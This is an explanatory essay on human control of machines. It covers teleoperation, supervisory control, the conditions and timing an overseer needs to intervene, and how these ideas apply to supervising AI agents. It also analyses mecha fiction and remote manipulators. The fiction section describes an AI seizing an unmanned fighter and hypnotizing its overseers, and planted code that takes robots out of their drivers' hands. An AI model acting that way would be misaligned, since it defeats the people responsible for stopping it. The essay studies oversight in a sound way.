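# Human control of remote, automated and autonomous machines, and what it implies for overseeing AI agents

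## How a person can control a machine

Human control of machines is a subject in human factors engineering, the field that studies how people and equipment work together. It covers a crane driver working the levers, a technician steering a robot arm in another room, and a pilot watching an autopilot fly. Since the middle of the twentieth century, computers have taken over more of the steering, and people have moved from driving machines towards watching them, with some power to stop or redirect them. Many programmers are now in the same position with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step direction. In all these cases, it matters whether the person can still intervene when the machine goes wrong.

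### The control loop

A person using a lawn mower looks at the edge of the uncut grass, decides to steer slightly left, pushes the handle, and looks again to see whether the wheels now follow the edge. If they don't, the person corrects the steering with the next push. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and observing the result a control loop, and they call the information about the result feedback. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes such a loop as a system that keeps adjusting its actions according to their effects, to reach or hold a desired state.

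A user who shut both eyes and pushed from memory would be working "open loop". The mower would still move, but nothing would correct it when it drifted. Whoever or whatever does the correcting closes the loop, and kinds of human control differ mostly in how much of that work a machine has taken over. ("Deciding", for a machine, means here only that its software selects the next movement.)

### From steering to absence

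Under direct control, the user of the mower senses, decides and acts. The engine only turns the blade.

The user could instead sit in the kitchen with a handheld controller and watch through a camera on the mower. Motors drive the wheels, but the user still decides every turn. This is teleoperation, in which a person continuously directs a machine's movements from a distance. A paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *Man-Machine Interface Issues in Space Telerobotics*, contrasts it with the factory robot, which repeats a programmed sequence in orderly surroundings and needs a person only to reprogram it or clear an interruption. Teleoperated robots do one-off jobs such as repair and rescue in hostile or distant places, and the purpose of teleoperation is to bring human judgement and dexterity to those jobs. But the operator has to cope with a sense of remoteness, follow many streams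 of information at once, and coordinate one or two arms that typically have six joints each. Any delay on the communication link interferes with all of this.

The owner of a robot mower marks a boundary in an app and sets a timetable. The mower's sensors detect the boundary, its software selects the turn and its motors carry it out. The owner checks on it now and then and can press stop. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally while a computer controls the machine using feedback from its sensors. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traced the name to the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more intelligent the staff,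 the less the manager has to get involved. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

Sheridan and Hennessy also allowed a looser sense of the term, in which the computer translates the person's commands into detailed movements, or summarizes data for display, but doesn't respond to its surroundings on its own. The two kinds of control can look alike to the supervisor, because everything passes through the computer in both cases. They differ when something unexpected happens, because only a machine that closes its own loop will react to information that no person has seen.

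The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience. (Sheridan's *Automation* lists six, counting the diagnosis of a problem separately.) The work is intermittent and relies more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once, and may not be able to assess it all even with full information.

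The mower's loop runs inside the owner's loop of looking, judging and occasionally pressing stop. The mower's may repeat many times a second, while the owner's might repeat once an hour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also models oversight as an outer loop around the task, and notes that the same person can have a role in both.

Finally, the owner goes on holiday and leaves the phone behind. The mower still follows the boundary and timetable the owner set, but nobody can change them or correct what it senses, decides and does. It was supervised on Friday and unsupervised on Saturday because the owner left, while the machine and its software stayed the same. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale makes finer distinctions between a person steering the machine and a person being absent.

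### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for the human's decision, like a mower that stops at every obstacle until its owner taps "continue". With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting, but the human can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and no human can intervene.

The phrase "in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses can serve as training data. Two people who agree that an AI system should have "a human in the loop" may therefore want the human to do quite different things.

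There is also disagreement about whether being in the loop counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, in which a person in the loop contributes something the process needs to produce any output, while a person on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events and can block, change or override the output. On this account, oversight is the job of the person on the loop. Someone who must approve every output is a step in the process, and provides no oversight if approval becomes routine. The warning about routine is fair, but it applies only to careless approval. An owner who checks the obstacle before tapping "continue" can catch an error as well as one who watches from the window.

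Neither label determines what the person can see, or when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that follow. And if an AI agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, the person is only being notified and cannot control that action.

### Autonomy, capability and authority

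A machine's capability is what it can do, its authority is what people allow it to do, and its autonomy is what it does without being asked. A robot mower might be able to cut the neighbour's meadow, be allowed to cut only its owner's lawn, and start every morning without being told to. Its owner can change any one of these without changing the others.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies this point to AI. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes autonomy a design choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple job. The paper also separates autonomy from "agency", which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background with only a calculator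 has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on the same two dimensions.

Agency in this sense is close to authority, but not identical. An agent that can run commands has the means to delete a folder even if its instructions forbid it, unless other software blocks the command. Usage also varies. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as a capability for researchers to measure, namely the capacity to operate without external guidance. Separating autonomy from capability is still useful for oversight, because a company that cannot make its agent more reliable can still give it fewer permissions or make it stop and ask more often.

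### Four conditions of useful control

An overseer is the person expected to catch and correct an automated system's errors, whether or not that person also operates it. The overseer has useful control only if they can notice a problem, understand it, act before the harm is done, and change the outcome by acting. Noticing and understanding a problem depend on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next.

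Two published accounts overlap considerably but start from different questions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a joint work of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that for oversight to reduce risk, the person needs causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020) describe a method for estimating how often nuclear plant staff will fail at a task. The method breaks a human action into mental and physical functions, any of which can fail.

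| Useful control | Sterz and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Epistemic access, plus the self-control to keep paying attention | Detection: noticing cues or gathering information |
| Understand it | Epistemic access: knowing enough about the risk and the remedy | Understanding: fitting the information into a mental model |
| Act before the harm is done | Self-control, to carry a decision through | Decisionmaking and action execution |
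| Change the outcome | Causal power over the system or its effects | No separate function |

The last row is easy to overlook because an overseer can do everything right and still fail it. Sterz and colleagues call such cases pseudo-options, for example a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where everyone ignores the overseer's decisions by default. Self-control also covers more than willpower. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, who may have a working stop button and excellent displays but whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander.

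The other two columns have no counterpart to fitting intentions. The four conditions of useful control cover what overseers could do, but not whether they want to do it. This omission matters when the overseer also has a stake in getting the job finished. Sterz and colleagues add that effectiveness comes in degrees, but they do not say how much is enough in a given setting.

### The time condition

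The third condition is partly a matter of arithmetic. Counting from the moment the trouble starts, the overseer can prevent lasting harm only if

**signal delay + time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone**

Suppose the mower's owner is at work, watching through a camera on the mower, when the machine turns towards a garden hose 4 metres away. The numbers are invented. The network delays the picture and the stop command by a total of 2 seconds. The owner takes 5 seconds to look up and notice, 3 seconds to realise that the green line in the grass is a hose, and 2 seconds to find and press the button. Stopping the mower therefore takes 12 seconds. At 0.4 metres a second, the blade reaches the hose in 10 seconds, so the stop comes 2 seconds too late even though the owner reacted sensibly. At half the speed, the mower would take 20 seconds to reach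 the hose, and the owner would stop it with 8 seconds to spare.

Slowing the machine can therefore help as much as hurrying the person. Sterz and colleagues list a slower rate of output among the design features that can aid an overseer. Making harm reversible also helps, because it gives the person more time to act. If an agent deletes a file that has a backup, the user may have days to restore it.

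The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2022 guidance on human error in reactor control accounts for variation in both the time operators have and the time they need. The time available starts when operators have received and acknowledged the cue and ends when a key measurement would cross its safety limit if nobody intervened. The time required covers detecting, understanding, deciding and executing, and it ends when the plant reaches the desired condition, which can be long after someone opens a valve. Analysts estimate a probability distribution for each and calculate the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. In one illustration, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. With the spreads assumed in the guidance, crews run out of time in roughly 3 cases in 1,000. This can happen even when the average margin is comfortable, because a small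 number of crews often need much longer than the rest. The commission accounts separately for the chance that a crew with enough time makes a mistake.

### AI agents and their overseers

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. There is no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools. The model selects an action, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next selection. This is a control loop that the computer closes, and it acts on files and websites as the mower acts on grass.

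The person who typed the request is therefore in much the same position as the robot mower's owner. Feng and colleagues sort agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Only the operator does most of the planning and deciding.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, checked the comparison against practice. They watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents for about 40 minutes each, on tasks from the developers' own projects, and then asked each one to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. From these they reworked Sheridan's five steps into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix manually, and update assets (reusable guidance for later tasks). The fit with supervisory control is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers explained Sheridan's framework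 to the developers before they drew, though they also told them not to feel bound by it. This problem affects the observations of developers at work less than it affects the diagrams.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a customer service system that the Chinese company Alibaba developed in 2024 to handle standardized chats. A designated worker monitored each chat and remained responsible for it. Because workers had limited attention, a separate algorithm flagged chats at risk of failing, and the worker then took over and finished the conversation. These workers were on the loop for most of the chat, since the system carried on unless someone stepped in, although the study's title uses the term "human-in-the-loop".

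The comparison with older automation has limits. Park and colleagues note that Sheridan's framework was developed for machines that carried out goals or instructions a person had specified. An agent decides much more about how to do the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that an agent's overseer is also often just its user, who may not have the training of a pilot or a reactor crew. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's opacity, adaptation and delegation to other agents make it harder for the operator to understand what it is doing and leave less time to intervene. They base this on a review of 240 documented testing practices and did not measure how operators perform.

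The obvious remedy, closer watching, can make an agent less useful. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) maps an agent's run onto Sheridan's functions and finds a conflict in the monitoring step, where a person who follows and corrects the agent throughout takes away the autonomy that made it worth using. The paper describes an alternative in which people exercise control before the agent acts and after it has finished.

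## Piloted, remote-controlled and autonomous robots in mecha fiction

Mecha is the Japanese genre of comics (manga) and animation (anime) about giant robots, which usually fight. Some of these robots obey a boy with a control box, some carry a pilot in the head, and some have no human operator, so the genre covers most of the range from direct steering to unattended operation. Many of the plots depend on control going wrong. A reader can therefore treat each work as a design and ask who or what senses, decides and acts, how people lose control, and whether anyone can regain it.

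### Heinlein's mechanical hands

The earliest case is Robert Heinlein's "Waldo", an American story with no giant robot. Heinlein published it under the name Anson MacDonald in the August 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Its hero, Waldo Farthingwaite-Jones, was born with muscles too weak to hold a spoon. He lives on a space station, where weightlessness lets him move about, and earns a fortune from mechanical hands that copy the movements of his own. He puts his arms into a "primary" pair to control a "secondary" pair elsewhere, for instance to operate a metal lathe.

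The robot-history site Cyberneticzoo reprints several of Heinlein's descriptions in *1942 – Waldo, Waldoes and Master Exoskeletons*. One pair of mechanical hands spans six feet from little finger to thumb. Others are half an inch across the palm, and Waldo uses those to build still smaller ones for work on nerves. The circuit that switches him from one size to another also changes the magnification of the picture, so the hands on his screen always look life-size and he never has to learn new movements. This is teleoperation in the strict sense, because Waldo does all the sensing (through the screen) and all the deciding. Heinlein made it easier than it is, because the hands on the screen follow Waldo's fingers "in exact, simultaneous parallelism", without the signal delay that troubles real operators.

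The hands' weak point is their power supply. Waldo's society runs on broadcast energy, and when the receivers begin to fail, his own devices malfunction too, according to the fan-edited site TV Tropes. He regains control by learning to repair the receivers with magic.

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *waldo* entry credits Heinlein with coining the word and lists no earlier use. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Waldo*, the word passed into general technical use and came to cover equipment for handling radioactive material. The roboticist Robin Murphy's site, Robotics Through Science Fiction, still gives it as a common name for a robot that a person operates remotely.

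Heinlein's influence on the machines themselves is much less clear than his influence on their name. Inventors filed patents on real hands of this kind from 1948, after his story appeared, but that doesn't show they got the idea from it. Heinlein said he took the idea from a 1918 article in *Popular Mechanics* about a man with the same muscle disease who had built himself a system of levers. Cyberneticzoo reports a search of every page of the magazine from 1917 to 1919 that did not find the article.

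### Why the pilot went inside

Japanese comics of the 1950s presented two opposite views of who should control a robot. In Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, a scientist builds a boy-sized robot to replace his dead son. Astro senses, decides and acts for himself. Nobody controls him, so people who want his help have to ask for it. Laws forbid Tezuka's robots to harm humans, but they protect people only if the robots obey them.

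In Mitsuteru Yokoyama's *Tetsujin 28-go* ("Iron Man No. 28"), which ran from 1956 to 1966, the robot's operator makes all the decisions. The Japanese army designed Tetsujin as a last-ditch weapon in the Second World War, and one of the developers left the remote controller to his ten-year-old son, Shotaro Kaneda. Shotaro watches the robot and tells it what to do, but it will obey anyone else who has the controller. Yokoyama had seen the 1931 film *Frankenstein* and concluded that the monster was neither good nor evil, and the theme song of the 1963 television version describes Tetsujin the same way. Shotaro can easily lose control of the robot, but he can easily regain control by getting the controller back. A 1992 sequel replaced the controller with a gun-shaped one that must be aimed at the robot, so the operator has to know where the robot is.

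Go Nagai loved both stories as a child, and for a long time could not think of a robot that didn't borrow too much from them. He eventually got the idea of a giant robot that a person could drive like a car from a traffic jam. In one account, he was stuck in the jam and wished his car would sprout arms and legs and walk over the cars in front; in another, he was watching the jam and thought of the drivers at the back. In *Mazinger Z* (1972), the teenager Koji Kabuto flies a small hovercraft into the robot's head, docks and controls it from there. Nagai had first planned a motorcycle that drove up the robot's back, but Kamen Rider, a popular television hero, already had a motorcycle.

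So the cockpit seems to have come from a wish to be original and a fantasy about traffic, and had little to do with safety, but it still changes how safe the design is. Koji needs no radio link to his robot, whereas his enemy, Dr Hell, starts out with ancient steel giants that work by remote control. Anyone stealing Koji's robot would also have to take the hovercraft. But the cockpit puts Koji in the middle of every fight. Shotaro could in principle stand behind a wall while Tetsujin took the blows, whereas anything that knocks Koji unconscious also leaves Mazinger without an operator.

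The anime critic Fred Patten read almost all of the genre's plots as metaphors for re-fighting the Second World War and defending Japan. That would explain the battles but not the cockpit, because Tetsujin is a leftover weapon from that war and has no pilot.

In *Mobile Suit Gundam* (1979), Yoshiyuki Tomino kept the human pilot but set out to treat robots as tools. He disliked the formulaic plots and barely hidden toy advertising of the shows he had worked on. Robots in the style he started are mass-produced, run out of ammunition, need maintenance and break down. They also have owners. Mitsuo Iso, an animator on *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, remarked that Gundam's young pilot, Amuro Ray, seems to acquire the robot as his own, although it is an expensive weapon that other people paid for. A pilot in the cockpit can control the robot, but authority over it may belong to somebody else, who may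 have kept a way to enforce that authority.

### When the software drives

*Patlabor: The Movie* (1989) gives the most realistic account among the later works of how a pilot can lose control. Its robots, called Labors, are piloted industrial machines, and many in Tokyo run a new operating system from their manufacturer. Some of them start moving violently, even with nobody aboard. The police trace the fault to the system's chief programmer, who planted a virus in the code and killed himself before the rampages attracted attention. The virus activates when a Labor's sensors pick up the low-frequency sound of wind passing tall buildings. A typhoon is due within two days, and a simulation predicts that it will set off every affected Labor in the city, because a huge steel structure in Tokyo Bay will amplify the sound.

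A driver in the cab can do nothing about this, because the software sits between the levers and the limbs and can stop passing on the driver's commands. Extra drivers wouldn't help, since all the machines run the same code and the same gust sets them off together. The investigators do have useful control. They compare incidents across many Labors, find what they have in common, and destroy the steel structure before the storm can cause the worst damage. Their own police Labors still work because a mechanic had kept the new system off them, except for a prototype, which attacks the team during the raid. Its pilot can't stop it, so a colleague, Noa Izumi, climbs out of her own damaged machine and fires a shotgun into the prototype's memory unit.

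In *Macross Plus* (1994), two test pilots are competing to have their aircraft chosen as the next fighter when the high command cancels the contest in favour of the Ghost X-9, which has no crew and so can turn and accelerate harder than a human body can bear. Sharon Apple, an artificial singer whose makers have fitted her with an illegal chip, then takes over the X-9 and a giant fortress. She hypnotizes the fortress's staff, so they can't intervene. One of the pilots, Guld Bowman, switches off the limiters that keep his aircraft within human tolerance. He catches the X-9 and rams it as the acceleration crushes him.

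The ending favours human pilots, and the government in the story bans AI development and resumes work on crewed fighters, though the plot also shows the pilots' weaknesses. Sharon hypnotizes the other pilot, Isamu Dyson, in his cockpit, and he nearly crashes before a friend's voice wakes him. The high command was also right about the unmanned fighter's performance, since Guld could match it only by killing himself.

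In *Mobile Suit Gundam Wing* (1995), armies begin to replace piloted robots with "mobile dolls", which have a computer instead of a pilot. Treize Khushrenada, an aristocratic officer, opposes them because he sees no dignity in a war that people fight without risking themselves. His objection would hold even if the machines never failed. People are still involved in the fighting, though. In the final battle, Dorothy Catalonia directs a force of dolls from a battleship, and one of the heroes goes aboard to confront her. The dolls work as intended, and the way to stop them is to reach the person giving the orders.

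### Override in *Neon Genesis Evangelion*

*Neon Genesis Evangelion* (1995–96), directed by Hideaki Anno, offers more on this subject than the others because most of the struggle over who controls the robots is among people on the same side. An organization called Nerv sends teenagers to fight monsters called Angels by piloting Evas, giant machines that are partly living tissue.

The seventh episode concerns a rival robot, Jet Alone, which carries a nuclear reactor. At its first public test it stops responding to radio commands and marches towards a city with the reactor close to meltdown. Major Misato Katsuragi of Nerv has an Eva hold Jet Alone back while she climbs inside it. The password that should erase its programming fails, so she tries to push the control rods in by hand, and at the last moment they slide in on their own. Nerv had sabotaged the test and never meant the reactor to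 melt down. Misato's intervention made no difference to the reactor, though a spectator would think she had stopped the robot just in time. This is a good reason to be careful with stories, including real ones, in which a disaster ends shortly after someone intervenes. The writers also planned a scene, later dropped, in which official permission to shut the robot down arrived after the emergency was over.

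In the eighteenth episode, an Angel takes over Eva-03 during a test with its pilot, Toji Suzuhara, inside. Gendo Ikari, Nerv's commander, orders the cockpit capsule ejected, but it is held in place by the Angel, which TV Tropes describes as having spread over it in a web of fungus-like strands. Gendo's son Shinji, piloting Eva-01, refuses to attack a machine with a person in it, so Gendo hands control of Eva-01 to the "dummy system". *Dummy System*, a page on the fan-written encyclopedia EvaWiki, describes this as an artificial pilot that imitates a real pilot's patterns of thought, so that the Eva responds as if a person were in command. Eva-01 tears Eva-03 apart and crushes the capsule while Shinji sits helpless inside Eva-01. Toji survives but loses a leg.

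Lost in the Movies' *Neon Genesis Evangelion, Episode 18* (2015), a critic's essay, describes both boys as hostages inside their own machines, Toji because of the Angel and Shinji because of the dummy system. That's true of the boys, but their commander, Gendo, had a choice only in Shinji's case. No human could call off the Angel, but Gendo chose to start the dummy system and let it finish. Shinji had noticed the problem, understood it and decided in time what to do, and he lacked only the power to change the outcome. Gendo could reply that two other Evas had already lost to this enemy and that his last pilot had stopped fighting. Father and son disagree about whether Nerv put a person in the cockpit to steer or to exercise judgement, and the answer determines whether the override was a safeguard or a failure.

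In the 2009 film retelling, *Evangelion 2.0*, the device also clamps Shinji's hands to the control levers and lowers a shield in front of his face. An inspector who checked only whether the pilot's hands were on the controls would have found nothing wrong.

The nineteenth episode reverses the positions, with Shinji shutting himself in Eva-01 and threatening to destroy headquarters with its remaining battery power. The bridge crew try to eject him, but he has locked the signal from his side, according to the script in EvaWiki's *FGC:Episode 19 Scene 01*. Gendo gets around the lock by having the crew raise the pressure of the cockpit liquid until Shinji passes out, as EvaWiki's *Episode 19* recounts. When another Angel attacks, Eva-01 rejects the dummy system and accepts only Shinji. He comes back to fight, but after the power runs out, the Eva gets up anyway and eats the Angel, with neither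 the pilot nor the commander controlling it.

### How people regain control, and what stories leave out

| Work | Who senses, decides and acts | How control fails | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waldo" | Waldo senses and decides; mechanical hands act | Power receivers fail | Waldo, after repairs |
| *Astro Boy* | The robot does all three | Humans never had control | Nobody; people can only persuade him |
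| *Tetsujin 28-go* | The holder of the box senses and decides; the robot acts | Someone steals the box | Whoever recovers the box |
| *Mazinger Z* | The pilot senses and decides; the robot acts | The pilot is hurt | Another pilot who can reach the head |
| *Patlabor* | The driver decides until the software takes over | Hidden code in the operating system | Nobody in the cab; others wreck the machine |
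| *Macross Plus* | The unmanned fighter does all three | Another AI seizes it | Nobody; a pilot rams it |
| *Gundam Wing* | The dolls sense and act; software or a distant commander decides | Armies choose to remove the pilots | Whoever can reach the commander |
| *Evangelion*, episode 18 | Shinji, then the dummy system | His commander overrides him | Perhaps the commander, but not Shinji |

In the older stories, people regain control by repairing or recovering something. In the later ones, the intended ways of stopping a machine (a password, an ejection signal, a radio command) tend to fail, and somebody has to shoot the machine, ram it or climb inside. Writers have good reason to make stop buttons fail, because a working one would end the story too soon, so these failures don't show that real stop buttons rarely work.

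The same goes for how often things fail and how badly. Nerv tries to run Eva-01 on the dummy system in two battles, and it works in one of them. The scriptwriters chose both results, so they can't be used to estimate the system's success rate. Anno had considered killing Toji, but he had promised a producer not to kill child characters, so the boy lost a leg instead. The severity of Toji's injury is therefore not evidence about the machine, as it would be for an investigator of a real accident.

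Fiction is good at making a control arrangement easy to understand. A child can see what is wrong with a robot that obeys whoever holds the control box, and *Patlabor* shows why a person at the controls may not protect against faulty software. A designer can check for both problems without knowing how likely they are.

The pilots themselves are a poorer guide to real operators. They panic, refuse orders, get hurt and fall under hypnosis, which makes for good drama, but they seldom watch a machine work perfectly for eight hours and then miss the one moment when it doesn't. The bored fleet overseer that Sterz and colleagues imagine would be a dull main character, and only measurement can establish how quickly such a person's attention fades.

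## Remote manipulators and signal delay

Nuclear laboratories in the 1940s needed to handle material too radioactive for anyone to touch. They kept it in "hot cells", behind walls thick enough to stop the radiation, and Raymond Goertz of the Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let a person outside the cell work inside it. Operators had very good control of the arms, but the same kind of arm was very slow to use over much longer distances, so engineers developed supervisory control.

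### Goertz's arms

The operator held a "master" arm, and a "slave" arm in the cell copied its movements. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) describes a master arm with joints like a person's, except that the elbow telescoped instead of bending. At first, steel tapes and other mechanical linkages connected the two arms. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, powered electrical and hydraulic systems soon replaced the linkages, and with the addition of closed-circuit television, the operator no longer had to be next door.

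The arms transmitted force in both directions, so when the remote hand met resistance, the master arm pushed back on the operator's hand. This force feedback let the operator feel whether a jar was touching the bench or a lid was starting to turn, both of which are hard to judge by eye.

An operator with these arms met all four conditions of useful control with little effort. If a jar slipped, they saw and felt it at once, and tightening their own grip immediately tightened the remote one. The operator could still be clumsy, but they made all the decisions, so they never had to work out what the system was doing.

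### Moving and waiting

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and the same to return, so an operator on Earth who moves a robot arm there sees the result about 2.6 seconds later. An operator who keeps steering during the delay is reacting to an old picture. They see that the arm is still too far left, push it further right, and then discover that the earlier push had been enough. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) reports that engineers had supposed signal delay would make remote manipulation impossible.

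Thomas Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In an experiment they published in 1963, people picked up a small block with a simple manipulator that could grasp and move in two directions, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell's *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) covered both simple and complex tasks. Most of the operators came up with the same strategy on their own, which Ferrell called "move-and-wait". They made a movement, stopped, and waited one full delay to see where the hand had ended up before moving again. Each movement was open loop, like pushing the mower with both eyes shut.

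The strategy keeps the work accurate but makes it slow, by an amount that Ferrell could predict. Let t₀ be the time a task takes without delay, N the number of waits and t_d the delay. Leaving out a small allowance for reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds, the time with delay is

**t ≈ t₀ + N × t_d**

Ferrell got N by counting the separate open-loop movements the task needed when there was no delay, so everything in the formula except t_d came from undelayed runs. The number of waits rose linearly with the task's difficulty, which he measured as the logarithm of the distance the hand has to move divided by the room for error at the end.

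Suppose that putting a peg in a hole takes 6 seconds at a bench and needs 8 waits (both numbers are invented). With the arm on the Moon, where the delay is 2.6 seconds, the same operator would need 6 + 8 × 2.6 = 26.8 seconds, which is tedious but bearable. Ferrell and Sheridan give the minimum delay for Mars as 188 seconds. The job there would take 6 + 8 × 188 = 1,510 seconds, or about 25 minutes, and the operator would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

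Ferrell's manipulator was rudimentary, so another MIT student, Black (1970), repeated the work in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* with one of Argonne's arms, which could move and turn in all directions. Running tape from the recording head of one video recorder to the playback head of another delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. Over 360 trials, three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, with an easy and a hard version of each task. All three students adopted move-and-wait without instruction. Average completion time again rose linearly with the average number of waits.

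The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black points out that the factor of ten is a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different factor. The delay affected final positioning most. In the plate task, a smaller hole made little difference to positioning time without the delay, but slowed the operators markedly with it.

Black had switched the force feedback off. Sheridan explains that continuous force feedback doesn't work with a delay, because the push arrives late at the same hand that is steering. The hand gives way a little, the master arm sends that movement out as a new command, and the system becomes unstable. Over long distances, the force feedback that made Goertz's arms so good therefore has to be removed or provided in another form. Without it, Black's operators sometimes pressed the remote hand down onto the table so hard that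 it could only move up, and wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they realised. Their own hands also drifted during the waits, since even breathing could shift the master arm. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm still and a simple visual display of force.

Move-and-wait also works only when nothing moves while the operator waits, which is true of handling blocks but not of many other tasks. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study with remote surgery in mind, people followed a path with a remote instrument. Once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause, which took longer but preserved their accuracy. When a set pace prevented them from pausing, accuracy fell substantially, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. Remote drivers have the same difficulty, because a car keeps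 moving while its driver waits for the picture. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) add the driver's reaction time to the network delay, and note that reaction time varies between drivers and situations.

### A computer at the far end

Engineers can't shorten the signal's trip to Mars, but they can reduce N. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed doing this by giving the remote arm its own sensors and computer, so that each command covers more of the task. If the operator in the invented example could place the peg with two commands instead of eight, the job on Mars would take 6 + 2 × 188 = 382 seconds, a little over 6 minutes.

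They considered leaving everything to a robot, but it would have had to cope with almost every contingency alone. The jobs they had in mind were varied and ill-defined, and for those a fully independent machine would need the same goals and abilities as its supervisor. Their compromise has three control loops:

- At the remote site, the computer reads the sensors and moves the arm towards a short-range goal. The signals in this loop don't have to cross the long distance.
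- The operator sets the goals, adjusts the machine's settings and, if necessary, guides the arm directly. This loop still suffers the full delay, but the operator uses it less often.
- A second computer, next to the operator, runs a model of the remote arm. The operator can try a command on the model and see a predicted result at once.

Sheridan describes a later version of the third loop that overlays a stick figure of the predicted arm on the delayed television picture. The overlay saved operators several waits because they could be more confident about a movement before stopping to check it.

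The remote computer needed instructions it could carry out without further input from the operator. In MANTRAN, a programming language from the same MIT laboratory, the basic instruction was to move the hand in a given direction until it had gone a certain distance or a touch sensor made contact. The program could then branch depending on whether the left or right side of the hand had touched an object. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes a supervisor's goals in the same form, as rules for what the machine should do if it senses a particular pattern and what it should do otherwise.

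Ferrell and Sheridan also calculated how much a person can shorten a computer's search by giving it subgoals. In their example, a pair of jaws has to move block A to a new place, but block B and a wall are in the way. If every object can be in any of 10 × 10 positions and the jaws can be open or closed, a computer that considers every possibility must search 2 million combinations. If the supervisor says "move B out of the way, then move A", the computer needs only two searches of 20,000 combinations each. This instruction removes 98% of the work, and the person doesn't have to steer anything or react quickly to give it.

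The first tests of the idea were less favorable. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer screen and gave operators three automatic routines, which could grasp the block, find the hole, and lower and release the block. The supervisory method took more training than direct control, and it reduced the demands on operators' vision and attention more than it saved time. Ferrell and Sheridan report that it didn't reduce the number of commands at first, because operators did worse on the part of the task they still had to do themselves. The operators had used the routines to make the job easier, while the experimenters wanted them to get a better score.

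The operators also wanted to watch the routines run. The display went blank during a routine unless they asked for the picture, and when a routine had bugs they often asked, to make sure the routine was still working. This seems sensible. Ferrell and Sheridan concluded that such a system needs plenty of automatic error checks for people to trust it. They thought that a reliable machine might report a successful manoeuvre with just "OK", but that when something went wrong in a complex system, person and machine might have to exchange a great deal of information to fix it.

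### The supervisor's five functions

A machine called SUPERMAN, for "supervisory manipulation", illustrates Sheridan's list of what a supervisor does (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn). Thurston Brooks built it while he was Sheridan's master's student. It was a computer-controlled Argonne arm intended for underwater work, and *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) describes its design.

| Function | What SUPERMAN's operator does |
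|---|---|
| Plan | Decides which object to pick up next, or where to dig |
| Teach | Demonstrates a movement with the master arm or enters commands, then places the hand on a particular nut or valve to show where the work is |
| Monitor | Watches the arm on television |
| Intervene | Switches to a takeover mode and moves the arm directly |
| Learn | Edits the program before using it again |

Once the operator had taught the computer to undo one nut, it could apply the same movements to a nut somewhere else as soon as the operator put the hand on it. Taking over from the computer was more awkward, because an overseer who has been watching is rarely in exactly the right position to take control. The master arm and the remote arm might be in different positions, and the system had to remove the mismatch before one could follow the other properly.

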